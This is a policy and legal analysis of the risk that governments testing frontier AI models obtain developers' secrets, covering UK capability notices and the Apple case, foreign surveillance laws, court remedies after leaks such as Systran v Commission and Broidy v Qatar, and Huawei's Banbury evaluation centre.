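The notice concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting for Apple's iCloud storage service. The setting keeps the encryption keys on the user's devices, so Apple cannot read the stored files even in response to a lawful request. Martin (2026) reports in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* that the government demanded that Apple retain the ability to read iCloud content. In February 2025 Apple withdrew the setting from Britain. New users there still can't turn it on, and existing users will eventually have to turn it off.

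American politicians objected. Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, ordered a legal review, and President Trump compared the demand to something one hears about in China. On 19 August 2025 Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a "back door" to Americans' encrypted data. The Financial Times then reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) says people believed the new order applied only to Britain. If so, American pressure protected users outside Britain but did not free Apple from the demand.

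Apple challenged the government in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears cases about surveillance. At first the Home Office wanted to keep even the existence of the case secret, but in April 2025 the judges named Apple and disclosed what the case was about. The tribunal later dismissed Apple's claim because circumstances had changed, and the company brought a second one in July 2026. Privacy International, Liberty and two individuals have a separate claim.

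On 19 November 2026 the tribunal rejected the government's argument that confirming the notice would damage national security. The judges said that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew about it (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*). They also inferred that the government had authorised some of the briefings behind the press reports. But they agreed that publishing the notice's contents would be harmful, and they have not yet decided whether the notice itself is lawful. The three judges write that the parties are aiming for a full hearing in the first half of 2027 (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026).

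The secrecy also limited what Apple could tell American politicians. Two members of the US Congress wrote to the tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the vice-president, the attorney general and their staff, but had forbidden it to discuss the matter further with Congress. An American AI developer that received a similar notice might need a British minister's permission to warn Congress.

### How a notice works

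A technical capability notice requires a company to maintain the technical means to obey later warrants, such as the ability to decrypt a suspect's files, but does not itself require the company to hand over any data. The *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* allows a notice to cover the removal of encryption that the company applied and to require action outside the United Kingdom.

Under Part 9 of the Act, the home secretary must consult the company and consider the cost, the technical feasibility and the number of users affected. She must also conclude that the notice is necessary and proportionate. A judicial commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, then reviews that conclusion and can refuse to approve the notice. The notice lasts two years unless the government renews or extends it.

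A company can ask for a review of a notice and need not comply with the disputed parts until the review ends. During that time, it must not change the service in a way that would make it less able to help the authorities. The Home Office can also secretly require a company that has already assisted with warrants to report certain planned changes in advance. Neither the company nor its staff may disclose a notice without permission.

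The Act applies to "telecommunications operators". Besides phone companies, the term covers foreign businesses that help people in Britain create, manage or store communications sent over a network, and the Act defines communications to include data of any description. A company that stores people's conversations with a chatbot probably qualifies.

If such a company planned to encrypt those conversations so that its own staff could not read them, the Home Office might use a capability notice to stop it. A notice would be much less suited to demanding a model's weights, because notices exist to help the authorities carry out warrants for communications and other data.

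A national security notice, a different order under the same Act, comes closer to what developers fear. It can require an operator in the United Kingdom to provide services that help an intelligence service work "more securely or more effectively". Read literally, this could include giving GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, access to a model that is good at finding software flaws. Ministers would need a judicial commissioner's approval, and they could not use the notice mainly to avoid a warrant. An American developer could argue that its London subsidiary does not control the model, though Google DeepMind would find that harder to argue.

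No notice to an AI developer has become public. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because a recipient would have to keep the notice secret, and the public learned of Apple's through the press.

### What other countries can demand

Britain is one of several countries that can compel companies to help in secret. Their laws differ mainly in who must obey and whether a judge is involved.

| Power | What the state can require | Who must comply | Secrecy | Review |
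|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: technical capability notice | The ability to carry out warrants | Telecommunications operators, including some abroad | Recipient may not disclose it | Judicial commissioner beforehand, tribunal afterwards |
| Britain: national security notice | Steps that ministers consider necessary for national security | Telecommunications operators in Britain | Recipient may not disclose it | Judicial commissioner beforehand, tribunal afterwards |
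| China: National Intelligence Law, 2017 | Support for intelligence work | All organisations and citizens | They must keep the work secret | No court approval, only complaints to the authorities |
| China: vulnerability rules, 2021 | Reports of security flaws to the industry ministry within two days | Makers of software and network equipment in China | Finders may not give unpublished flaws to foreigners, except the product's maker | No court approval |
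| United States: FISA Section 702 | Communications of chosen foreigners abroad | Communications and cloud companies, and many firms with access to their equipment | Providers must protect the secrecy of the collection | A court approves the programme, not each target |
| United States: CLOUD Act, 2018 | Customers' data, wherever it is stored | Communications and cloud companies under US jurisdiction | A court can order the provider not to tell the customer | A judge must issue a warrant for content |
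| Australia: Assistance and Access Act, 2018 | Technical help, including building new capabilities | Almost any online service with a user in Australia | Up to five years in prison for disclosure | No court approval beforehand, limited review afterwards |

China's intelligence law has the widest reach because it is not limited to one industry. Lawyers disagree about how much its requirement to act "in accordance with law" restricts officials. But a developer could not safely rely on a Chinese tester's promise to withhold findings from the intelligence services, because China has no independent court to enforce that promise against them.

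China's vulnerability rules are narrower but more immediate. Researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, reported in 2023 that flaws submitted to the industry ministry could reach the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. The rules were written for ordinary software and equipment, so it isn't clear that they cover a jailbreak. But if an AI model found a flaw in a Chinese company's product, the company would have two days to tell the state, perhaps before it had a fix. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act also makes manufacturers report flaws to public authorities, but only flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

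Section 702 of America's Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) allowed intelligence agencies to collect foreigners' communications from American companies without a separate court order for each target. Congress let it expire on 12 June 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), existing orders remain in force until they expire, and companies must still obey them. In March, a court reportedly approved the programme for a year, so collection could continue until 17 March 2027, according to a Brennan Center calculation cited in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). After that, unless Congress renews the law, the agencies will generally need an order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

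In mid-November members of both parties were trying to restore the section before the new Congress meets, possibly through the annual defence bill. Much of the argument is about whether agencies should need a warrant to search the collected material for Americans' messages, a reform that would not help a foreign tester or customer.

Congress had widened the law in 2024. It now covers any service provider with access to equipment that may transmit or store communications, apart from a few such as hotels and restaurants (GovInfo, *Additional Procedures Regarding Certain Persons Outside the United States*). Goitein (2026), a critic of the programme, told Congress that the government could now compel help from "a dizzying range" of American companies and organisations.

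Most of AISI's staff are non-Americans outside the United States who send prompts to American companies, so US agencies could in principle target them and learn which attacks worry Britain. This risk is another reason for AISI's practice of keeping classified information out of the models it tests.

Australia's law, unlike Britain's, bars the authorities from making a company build a "systemic weakness" into its products, although companies and officials can disagree about what that term means.

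### Three ways information could reach an intelligence agency

The government could order the developer or the tester to hand over information, or it could let the tester share what it knows.

Britain's ability to serve an order on a developer depends mostly on the company's presence in the country. If the company sells a chatbot in Britain, the Home Office can try to serve it with a capability notice whether or not AISI has had access to its models. Keeping the weights in California gives them some practical protection, because staff in London may be unable to reach them. It protects users' conversations less, because the law expressly covers services that foreign companies provide to people in Britain.

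An order to the tester is a more realistic concern when the tester is a private firm than when it is AISI. The British Act counts anyone who controls a telecommunication system in the country as an operator, which may include a company with an ordinary office network. Such a firm could receive a national security notice and be unable to tell the developer. AISI is part of the government, so ministers can ask for its findings without serving a notice.

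Voluntary sharing is the easiest of the three for the British government. Section 19 of the Counter-Terrorism Act 2008 lets anyone give information to the intelligence services for their work, and says that doing so does not breach a duty of confidence. Data protection law still applies, but it protects personal information rather than a company's trade secrets. AISI could therefore sign a strict non-disclosure agreement and still lawfully pass a developer's secrets to GCHQ. No judge would have to approve this, and nobody would have to tell the developer.

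Keeping the model on the developer's servers limits what the tester can give away, as the following table shows.

| Route | Tester has a copy of the weights | Model stays with the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Order to the developer | Whatever the law lets the state demand from the company | The same |
| Order to the tester | Weights, findings and confidential documents | Findings, confidential documents and possibly a login |
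| Voluntary sharing | Weights, findings and confidential documents | Findings, confidential documents and answers to an agency's questions |

An intelligence agency would not need its own login if it could ask a tester to put questions to the model. The tester might use a helpful-only version to find a flaw in a foreign government's software, for example, and pass it to the agency. The companies would struggle to notice, because they agreed to keep no logs of AISI's tests. There is no public evidence that AISI has done this. A developer could make it harder by recording the general subject of each test, though AISI would probably object.

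If an unreleased model finds a serious flaw in a popular program during a test, its developer would normally want the program's maker to fix it, but an intelligence agency that learns of the flaw first may prefer to delay reporting it. In 2018 GCHQ published a description of how it decides whether to tell a manufacturer about a flaw or keep it for intelligence work, and the United States has a similar process.

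### How close the testers are to the agencies

AISI has had links to British intelligence from the beginning. The Frontier AI Taskforce, which became the institute, had an advisory board that included the director of GCHQ and a deputy national security adviser. When ministers renamed the institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, they said it would draw on the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. They also announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, the department that gave Apple its notice.

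CAISI's links to intelligence agencies are at least as close. In November 2024 its predecessor set up a group on testing AI for national security, with members from several government bodies, including the National Security Agency. When the Commerce Department renamed the centre in 2025, it told CAISI to work with the intelligence community. The executive order of June 2026 went further by giving the NSA's director a say in which models are dangerous enough for early government access.

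These links make sense because intelligence agencies know how hostile states attack networks and which knowledge about weapons is truly secret, and a tester without their advice could easily misjudge a model. The links do not show that either institute has improperly passed on a company's secrets, but because of them a developer cannot realistically assume that findings will stay with the scientists who made them.

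A tester can also belong to an intelligence agency. The Chinese centre that signed Microsoft's source code agreement in 2003 is part of the Ministry of State Security, according to researchers at Recorded Future, an American security company. If they are right, Microsoft's dealings with the centre exposed its code directly to an intelligence service, which did not need an order or a separate tester to share the code later.

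An American developer may worry more than its government about AISI's links. GCHQ and the NSA have shared intelligence for decades, and the US government told Britain's cyber agency about the cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026, so US officials might not mind if GCHQ saw a list of jailbreaks. The developer might still mind, because its customers abroad could object if they learned that a foreign spy agency knew how to get past its safeguards.

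### The same complaint about American law

Europeans have made a similar complaint about American companies for years. On 10 June 2025 a French Senate inquiry into public procurement questioned Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, under oath. The senators asked whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to foreign authorities without France's agreement. "No, I can't guarantee that," he replied, according to the Senate's report as quoted in Pixel Envy's *French Data Under U.S. Firms Is Not Protected From U.S. Government Access*.

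The data was in European data centres, but the CLOUD Act applies to data a company controls wherever it is stored. ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* reports that Microsoft's representatives admitted they could not oppose an American injunction for data hosted in France.

Microsoft gave a fuller defence in May 2026, when Corine de Bilbao, the president of Microsoft France, told a National Assembly inquiry under oath that the company had never disclosed a French public-sector customer's data to a foreign authority. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026) records her saying that the CLOUD Act does not allow bulk access, and that a judge must find probable cause that the content contains evidence of a serious crime. She added that Microsoft challenges demands that are too broad or conflict with another country's law.

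Her description of the CLOUD Act is reassuring, but it does not apply to Section 702, which lets the agencies choose targets without showing a judge probable cause for each one. They had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025. That is a tiny share of the people who use American online services, but a foreign ministry or an AI developer is a much more likely target than an ordinary customer.

A French hospital that uses an American model is therefore in a similar position to an American developer that lets AISI test its model. Both have to trust a foreign organisation that could receive a secret legal demand, and their own governments could not protect that organisation from it. The hospital may have more to lose, since it sends patients' records to the American company every day, while AISI receives selected information about a model for a few weeks.

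European developers face the risk too. If a European developer stores its weights on servers rented from an American cloud company, the weights are customer data, and an American court could probably order the company to produce them. Investigators would need a reason to think the weights were evidence of a crime. The developer can reduce the risk by changing who hosts the model.

### Does refusing tests protect a developer?

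A supporter of foreign testing can answer that most of these powers apply to companies because of their ordinary business. Apple got its notice because it offered online storage to people in Britain, and it had not let any British institute examine its encryption. OpenAI and Anthropic sell chatbots in Britain, so the Home Office could still try to serve them with a notice if they stopped working with AISI. They would have to withdraw the affected service, as Apple did with one setting, or leave the country to escape the law.

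This convincingly answers the fear that testing would let Britain seize a company's models or its users' conversations. The answer is weaker where a developer has no other business in the country. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, for instance, so sending staff or equipment there for a test would expose it to Chinese law in a way it now avoids. A small developer with no customers in a friendly country might still become a "telecommunications operator" there by opening its API to a government tester.

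The answer also does not cover what the testing produces. Before a test, GCHQ would have to find its own way past a model's safeguards. Afterwards, another part of the same government has a list of methods that work, along with details of the safeguards that the developer would never have given an ordinary customer. The developer can make some of that list obsolete by fixing the faults before release, but only if the tester reports them promptly.

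Britain could reduce the remaining worry by publishing rules on when AISI may share a developer's information with the intelligence services, and by telling the developer when it does. Ministers would probably want an exception for urgent threats. These commitments would not override the Counter-Terrorism Act unless Parliament changed it, but if Britain broke them, the developer could cite that when AISI asked to test its next model.

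## Systran v Commission and a developer's remedies after a leak

If a government tester leaks a developer's secrets, the developer may be able to sue for compensation, but it must sue in a court that has the power to hear the case. The French software company Systran accused the European Commission of passing its know-how to another contractor. Systran won about €12 million in 2010 but had to repay it in 2013 because the court that awarded it lacked that power.

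### The tender of 2003

Systran makes machine translation software. In *European Commission v Systran SA* (2013), the Court of Justice of the European Union traced the dispute to 1975, when the Commission began using an early version that ran on mainframe computers. For years the Commission paid the companies that became the Systran group to improve the system and add languages. Systran later wrote a new version for Unix and Windows, and between 1997 and 2002 its Luxembourg subsidiary adapted the Commission's system to run on them too. Under the first contract for this work, the system remained the Commission's property "except where industrial or intellectual property rights already exist".

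On 4 October 2003 the Commission invited bids to maintain and improve the adapted system. Systran warned that the work would probably infringe its rights. The Commission replied that Systran had not proved it had any rights, and gave part of the work to a company called Gosselies. According to Systran, Gosselies hired some of the staff whom Systran's Luxembourg subsidiary had laid off for lack of orders from the Commission.

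The know-how reached Gosselies without any theft, because the new contractor needed access to the program's internals to do the work. An AI developer's secrets could leave a government the same way, through an evaluator the government hires.

Systran complained to the European Ombudsman, who found no maladministration but did not rule on the company's rights. In January 2007 Systran sued the Commission for about €50 million. It also asked the court to stop the Commission from using its know-how and to have some of the data confiscated or destroyed.

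The General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, ruled for Systran on 16 December 2010. It found that the Commission's version shared core material with Systran's own Unix product, and that Gosselies had to alter that material to do the work. It held that technical secrets a company gives the Commission for one purpose may not go to a third party for another without the company's permission. The court awarded Systran €12,001,000, or 24% of the claim, according to the court's *The General Court orders the Commission to pay Systran liquidated damages* (2010). This included €7 million for the fees the Commission would have owed from 2004 to 2010 if it had asked permission, €5 million for the possible effect on Systran's business, and €1,000 for non-material damage. The court counted its own press release as further compensation for the harm to Systran's reputation.

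### Why the contracts decided the case

Under the EU treaties, the EU's own courts hear non-contractual claims for damages against the EU, such as a claim that an official's negligence injured a passer-by. National courts hear contractual claims unless the contract gives jurisdiction to the EU courts. None of Systran's contracts did so, as one sent disputes to arbitration under Belgian law and the later ones chose Luxembourg law and Luxembourg's national courts.

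Systran based its claim on copyright and know-how, which exist without any contract. The General Court agreed that the claim was non-contractual, because it found nothing in the contracts that allowed the Commission to show Systran's know-how to others. But it had to study nearly three decades of contracts to decide this.

The Court of Justice held that this was a mistake. An EU court may look at the contracts briefly to see what kind of dispute it has, but it must decline the case if it needs to interpret them to decide whether the institution acted lawfully. The Commission's permission to bring in Gosselies depended on the contracts, so only the courts or arbitrators named in them could decide whether it had that permission. The Court of Justice therefore dismissed the claim without considering the Commission's seven other grounds of appeal or deciding whether the Commission had wronged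 Systran.

The rule makes some sense, because otherwise any supplier could take a contract dispute to the EU courts by calling it a copyright infringement. But it was hard on Systran, which learned more than six years after suing that it was in the wrong court. The company repaid the €12,001,000 on 26 June 2013, according to SYSTRAN's *First Semester 2013 Interim Report* (2013). The repayment was about twice its revenue for the first half of that year.

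Systran had started new proceedings in Luxembourg a week earlier. SYSTRAN's *Rapport financier semestriel au 30 juin 2014* (2014) shows that the two sides were still exchanging written arguments a year later, and that the Commission's lawyer was asking for three more months. When a South Korean company bought Systran in 2014, it promised the selling shareholders 70% of any net compensation if Systran won within ten years.

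The distinction matters for AI testing because some access is compulsory and some is voluntary. If the AI Office orders a developer to open a model under Article 92 of the AI Act, the two need not have a contract, so the developer can take a claim to the EU courts. ENISA uses Mythos by agreement, so a claim over a leak from ENISA would probably go to whichever court that agreement names. A developer could also make it less clear which court has jurisdiction by signing a detailed protocol with the Commission during a compulsory evaluation, as BSA proposed for access logs. If the protocol covered who may see what, the Commission could argue, as it did against Systran, that only a national court can interpret it.

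### Suing the Commission

Suppose an outside expert appointed by the Commission examines an American developer's model and gives the design of its safeguards to a competitor. Government testers already see parts of such designs. Suppose also that a licence to use the design would have cost €2 million a year for three years, and that the developer loses €10 million in profit on contracts it can link to the leak.

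The developer would sue under Article 340 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), which makes the EU pay for damage that its institutions or staff cause in performing their duties. It would have to show that:

- the Commission broke a rule meant to protect people or companies like the developer
- the breach was sufficiently serious
- the breach directly caused the damage.

A breach is sufficiently serious if the institution manifestly and gravely disregarded the limits of its discretion. If it had little or no discretion, simply breaking the rule may be enough.

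Article 78 of the AI Act should satisfy the first condition, because it protects companies' trade secrets and source code. It makes an exception for the cases in Article 5 of the EU's trade secrets directive, which protects journalists and people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. That exception might cover an expert who told a newspaper that a model's safeguards didn't work, but not one who sold the safeguards' design to a rival. The Commission has no discretion to allow such a sale, so the developer has a good argument that the breach was serious.

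The developer would find it harder to hold the Commission responsible for what the expert did. The Commission would argue that an expert who sells secrets is not performing a duty for the EU. The developer would then need to prove a failure by the Commission itself, such as appointing the expert without the security assessment that the July 2026 regulation requires.

One old case helps the developer. In the 1970s Stanley Adams told the Commission that his employer, the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, was breaking competition law. The Commission gave Hoffmann-La Roche documents that identified him as the source, and he was arrested in Switzerland. In 1985 the Court of Justice held the Commission liable for breaching its duty of confidentiality, but only for half the damage, because Adams had also been careless.

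The developer also has to show that the competitor got the design from the expert and didn't work it out independently. Access logs would help, but the Commission may have ordered the developer to switch them off. Marián Kočner, a Slovak businessman, had a similar problem proving the source of a leak after private messages from his phones reached the press. In 2024 the Court of Justice awarded him €2,000 from Europol, the EU's police agency, without making him prove whether Europol or the Slovak authorities had leaked the messages. But that ruling relied on the joint liability in Europol's founding law, and the AI Act has no equivalent.

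If the developer succeeds, a court that followed the General Court's method in Systran could award €6 million in licence fees and €10 million for lost business. The award for lost business is less certain because the harm must be "actual and certain", a condition at issue in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Gérard Buono and Others v European Commission* (2014). If the developer has a 50% chance of proving the source of the leak and then a 40% chance of holding the Commission responsible, the claim's expected value is 0.5 × 0.4 × €16 million, or €3.2 million, before legal costs.

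Companies do win large sums under Article 340, but slowly. The airline group SAS should receive about €14.44 million from the Commission in unpaid interest on a cancelled fine, according to MLex's *SAS, Air Canada win EU court appeals over unpaid interest*. SAS sued in 2021, and the EU General Court did not hold its hearing until June 2025. That claim was also simpler than one over a leak, because SAS did not have to prove who had passed information to whom.

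### Suing the British government

If AISI had appointed the expert, the developer could sue the British government in the High Court in London. The memorandums that ministers signed with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are not legally binding, so they would not support a claim for breach of contract. But English law protects confidential information even without a contract. The developer would have to show that the information was confidential, that the recipient knew or should have known it was, and that someone used or disclosed it without permission. The design of a safeguard that a company shows only to vetted testers would easily meet the first two conditions.

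As in Brussels, the government could deny responsibility for the expert. In 2014 an auditor at the supermarket chain Morrisons published the payroll details of almost 100,000 colleagues. The Supreme Court decided in 2020 that Morrisons was not liable, because he was pursuing a personal vendetta and not doing his job. English law is even less willing to hold a client liable for the wrongs of an independent contractor. The developer would therefore have a better case if it could show that AISI itself was careless, for instance by letting the expert take the design home.

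The court could order the expert and the competitor to stop using the design. In a private claim like this, it normally can't make such an order against the government and can only declare the developer's rights. It might also treat the licence fee and the lost profits as two measures of the same loss, in which case the developer would recover about €10 million.

A competitor could also simply ask AISI for the information. Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 gives anyone the right to request documents from a government department, which must normally answer within 20 working days. Two exemptions protect most of what a developer hands over:

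- Section 41 covers information that the government obtained from someone else in confidence, if that person could successfully sue over its release.
- Section 43 covers trade secrets and information that would harm someone's commercial interests, but officials must release it if the public interest in disclosure is greater.

Section 41 fits AISI's own test results less well, because AISI produced them and didn't obtain them from the developer. AISI would have to rely on section 43, or on the exemptions for national security and preventing crime, to withhold a list of jailbreaks. It would have good grounds to withhold the list, but officials make that decision and the developer can't veto it.

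### Suing a foreign state in an American court

An American developer might prefer to sue at home. The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act gives foreign states immunity in US courts unless an exception applies, such as those for commercial activity and for wrongs committed in the United States. Both of these exceptions are narrow, as *Broidy Capital Management, LLC v. State of Qatar* (2020) shows. The Ninth Circuit, which decided the case, is the federal appeals court that covers California, where many AI developers are based.

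Elliott Broidy, an American investor, had publicly accused Qatar of supporting terrorism. He alleged that agents working for Qatar hacked his company's servers in Los Angeles thousands of times in early 2018 and gave embarrassing documents to journalists. He sued under several laws, including two that protect trade secrets. The judges dismissed the case even though they assumed his allegations were true.

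The commercial exception depends on the nature of the state's act, not its purpose. The judges held that spying on a foreigner is something states do, not a way private parties trade. But they distinguished Broidy's case from one where a state steals the trade secrets of a "commercial rival" and uses them against that rival. If a government passed a developer's safeguard design to a state-owned AI company, the developer could rely on that distinction.

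Voluntary testing may also look commercial, because private firms such as METR and Apollo Research test models under contract too. A state that breaks a confidentiality agreement during such testing is arguably acting like any other contractor. The argument fails for compulsory evaluations, because no private firm can threaten to fine a developer for refusing access.

A developer relying on the exception for wrongs faces two further obstacles. In the Ninth Circuit, at least one entire wrong must take place in the United States. A leak might meet that test if an expert copied a file in San Francisco and gave it to a competitor there, but a leak in London would not. States also keep their immunity for policy choices, which American law calls discretionary functions. Qatar won on this point because neither Qatari law nor any clear rule of international law forbade what its agents allegedly did.

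A British official might not get the same protection, because the judges accepted that the exclusion does not apply when an official breaks his own country's law. In an earlier case, Taiwan could not rely on the exclusion after one of its officials ordered a murder that Taiwanese law prohibited. British law forbids a tester from selling a developer's secrets, so Britain could hardly call the sale a policy choice. But the act only makes a state answer for officials and employees who were acting within their jobs, and Britain would say that an outside expert who sold secrets was not its official or employee and that the sale was not part of the job.

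A developer that overcame these obstacles could not get punitive damages from the state. It might also struggle to collect any damages it won, because American courts can generally seize only property that the state uses for commerce.

### The expert, the competitor and the officials

The expert and the competitor are easier to sue than the state. When Qatar's immunity blocked his claim, Broidy also sued its American public relations contractors. In *Broidy Capital Management LLC v. Muzin* (2021), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused the contractors immunity. In *DC Circuit Rejects Common Law Immunity Claims By Private Contractors*, Steptoe, the law firm that represented Broidy, calls the limits on such immunity claims strict, especially where the foreign government has not asked the State Department to grant immunity. A government that made this request for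 its expert might therefore improve the expert's chances of immunity.

The Ninth Circuit has also rejected an immunity claim by NSO, an Israeli company that sold spyware to governments. WhatsApp had accused NSO of attacking about 1,400 devices, according to UC Davis School of Law's *NSO Group Loses Immunity Claim at the Ninth Circuit*. WhatsApp sued in 2019, and a jury awarded it about $168 million in 2025. The judge then cut this to roughly $4 million but ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp.

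A British or European expert who has never worked in the United States could object that an American court has no power over them. A California judge dismissed Broidy's claims against Qatar's contractors on similar grounds, because the contractors, though American, had too little connection with California.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 would let the developer sue both the expert and a competitor that knew or should have known where the design came from. It can apply to a theft abroad if an act that furthered it took place in the United States. A court can award the developer's losses, plus up to twice that amount if the theft was wilful and malicious, so the €10 million in the example could become €30 million. In 2024, seven years after Motorola sued Hytera, a Chinese radio maker, an appeals court upheld such an award to Motorola of $135.8 million in compensation plus twice that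 amount.

Prosecutors can also bring criminal charges. Under the US Economic Espionage Act of 1996, stealing trade secrets for a foreign government carries up to 15 years in prison, and stealing them for a competitor carries up to 10. Britain's National Security Act 2023 allows up to 14 years for taking trade secrets on behalf of a foreign power.

Officials who stay at home or have immunity are hard to prosecute. EU officials have immunity for official acts unless the EU waives it. But in 2018 Belgium extradited Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, to the United States for trial over a plot to steal secrets about jet engines. He was sentenced to 20 years in prison in 2022 and returned to China in a prisoner exchange in 2024. Prosecution may deter other experts, but it does little to compensate the developer.

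A developer's last possible remedy is arbitration under an investment treaty. Many of these treaties let a foreign company bring a claim against a government that seizes its investment or treats it unfairly, and trade secrets often count as investments. But the United States has no such treaty with Britain or with the EU as a whole. A developer could try to claim through a subsidiary in a country that has a treaty with the state that leaked the secret, but it would still have to show that it had invested in that state. Letting testers in London send prompts to a server in California probably isn't an investment in Britain.

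Here are the three main routes for the safeguard design, with rough estimates of the awards and times.

| | Commission | British government | American courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum | General Court in Luxembourg | High Court in London | Federal district court |
| Hardest thing to prove | That the Commission itself was seriously at fault | That the government is responsible for the expert | That immunity does not apply, or that the court has power over the expert and competitor |
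| Likely award if the developer wins | Up to €16 million | About €10 million | Up to €30 million from the expert and competitor, or €10 million from the state |
| Deadline to sue | Five years after the damage | Usually six years | Three years after the developer should have discovered the theft |
| Time to a final result | Four to seven years | Two to five years | Three to seven years |

The competitor is usually the best defendant, because it has the money, it has used the secret, and a court can order it to stop. But the developer should check the deadlines for suing before choosing a court. Systran spent six years in the wrong court, and a developer that did the same could miss the deadline for suing in the right one.

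### Why money is a poor remedy

All these awards depend on a court being able to put a price on the secret. A licence fee is a reasonable price for a safeguard design, which one company might license to another. No developer would license its weights to a hostile state, so there is no comparable fee for stolen weights. Much of the harm would also fall on other people, such as the victims of attacks using the stolen model, and the developer's award would not compensate them.

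Court orders can't restore secrecy either. A judge can make a known competitor delete its copy, but not an anonymous group that has already passed on the file. If the safeguard design becomes public, it stops being a trade secret, and other companies that learn of it innocently can generally use it.

Developers also replace AI models much faster than courts decide cases. Anthropic replaced Mythos 5.1 after 69 days, while the General Court took 1,421 days to rule on Systran's claim. A developer would get its award long after the stolen version had lost most of its value.

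A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million for refusing the Commission access, but if it complied and the Commission's expert leaked its safeguards, it could recover at most €16 million in the example.

### Terms that would help

A developer can avoid some of these problems by making a binding agreement before the test.

| Term | Effect after the leak |
|---|---|
| Governing law and a named court | The developer knows where to sue and which rules apply |
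| Waiver of immunity | An American court can hear a claim against the state |
| Audit rights | Records show who opened the design and when |
| Agreed damages | The developer must prove the leak but not the size of its loss |
| Named staff | Fewer people could have leaked the design |
| Return or destruction of material | Less remains for anyone to leak after the test |

A contract clause naming the court would have helped Systran most. Article 272 of the TFEU lets the EU courts hear contractual disputes if the contract says so, and if all of Systran's contracts had said so, the General Court could have interpreted them itself. An American developer that wants to sue Britain in American courts needs a waiver of immunity, and to collect any money awarded it needs another waiver that covers seizing property.

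Every legal route requires the developer to prove its case, and audit rights and limiting access to named staff help with that. The developer may never find out who leaked a design that 40 people had access to. If only four people had access and each received a slightly different copy, the version that reaches a competitor could identify who leaked it.

Governments would probably resist agreed damages the most. English courts enforce an agreed sum unless it is out of all proportion to the interest it protects, so €10 million for leaking a safeguard design could be valid. A ministry might accept that figure as an upper limit, but it seems very unlikely to promise to pay the full value of a frontier model's weights. Never handing over a copy protects the weights better than agreed damages would.

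No government is known to have published an AI testing agreement that makes any of these terms enforceable. The British memorandums don't bind either side. The UK government says the one with Google DeepMind is "without prejudice to any existing or future binding agreements", so AISI may have separate, unpublished confidentiality contracts.

NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* described the 2024 memorandums with Anthropic and OpenAI as frameworks for collaboration. Jackson's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024) said they were not legally binding. ENISA's unpublished agreement with Anthropic may contain stronger terms.

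## Arrangements that let foreigners test a model without taking it away

Compensation comes late and covers little of the harm from a leak, so a developer is better off if the tester never holds anything worth stealing. Companies have tried several ways to arrange this. Huawei opened a test centre in Britain in 2010, Microsoft lets officials read its source code in company buildings, and since 2024 developers have experimented with sealing a model and its test inside a chip.

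### Huawei's centre in Banbury

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement between the Chinese company and the British government. British phone companies were installing Huawei's equipment in networks the whole country depended on, and officials wanted to know how risky that was. The centre's engineers examined the equipment and its source code.

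Huawei owned and paid for the centre, while GCHQ vetted the staff. According to the technology news site Verdict, Oliver Dowden, then culture secretary, told a parliamentary committee in July 2020 that the centre was legally part of Huawei to protect the company's intellectual property. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* records 39 staff at the end of 2020. They needed the same clearance as members of the intelligence services, and recruits worked under escort, typically for six months, until they got it.

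The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) chaired the oversight board, and a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair. Each year the accountancy firm Ernst & Young checked whether the centre could work independently of Huawei's headquarters. For 2020, the firm found that Huawei had fulfilled six of nine hardware requests late. The audit did not cover the staff's technical ability or the security of the building and its computers, so Huawei could not use it to judge how safe its secrets were.

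When the engineers found a flaw, they normally told the NCSC, the affected phone companies and Huawei at the same time. If the flaw was important enough, Huawei might have to wait for the full details while Britain protected its networks. This happened in 2019, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020*. An AI developer might well reject such a term, because GCHQ would know of a working attack before the developer could fix it.

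The centre produced good evidence about the quality of Huawei's engineering. In 2019 it evaluated 42 products and found critical flaws in fixed-line equipment. Huawei's repair introduced another major problem, and the NCSC made the company rewrite the code. The NCSC blamed the defects on poor engineering and did not believe the Chinese state had caused them. The board said in its *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* report (2017) that it was satisfied with the handling of the risks, but for 2019 it could offer only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage them in the long term.

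It was much harder to confirm that the source code the engineers examined produced the same program that was running in British networks, a match called binary equivalence. By the end of 2019, nine years after the centre opened, they had confirmed this for just eight product builds. Huawei also supplied five versions of its 5G base station to four British phone companies, and the engineers could not assume that a finding about one version applied to the others.

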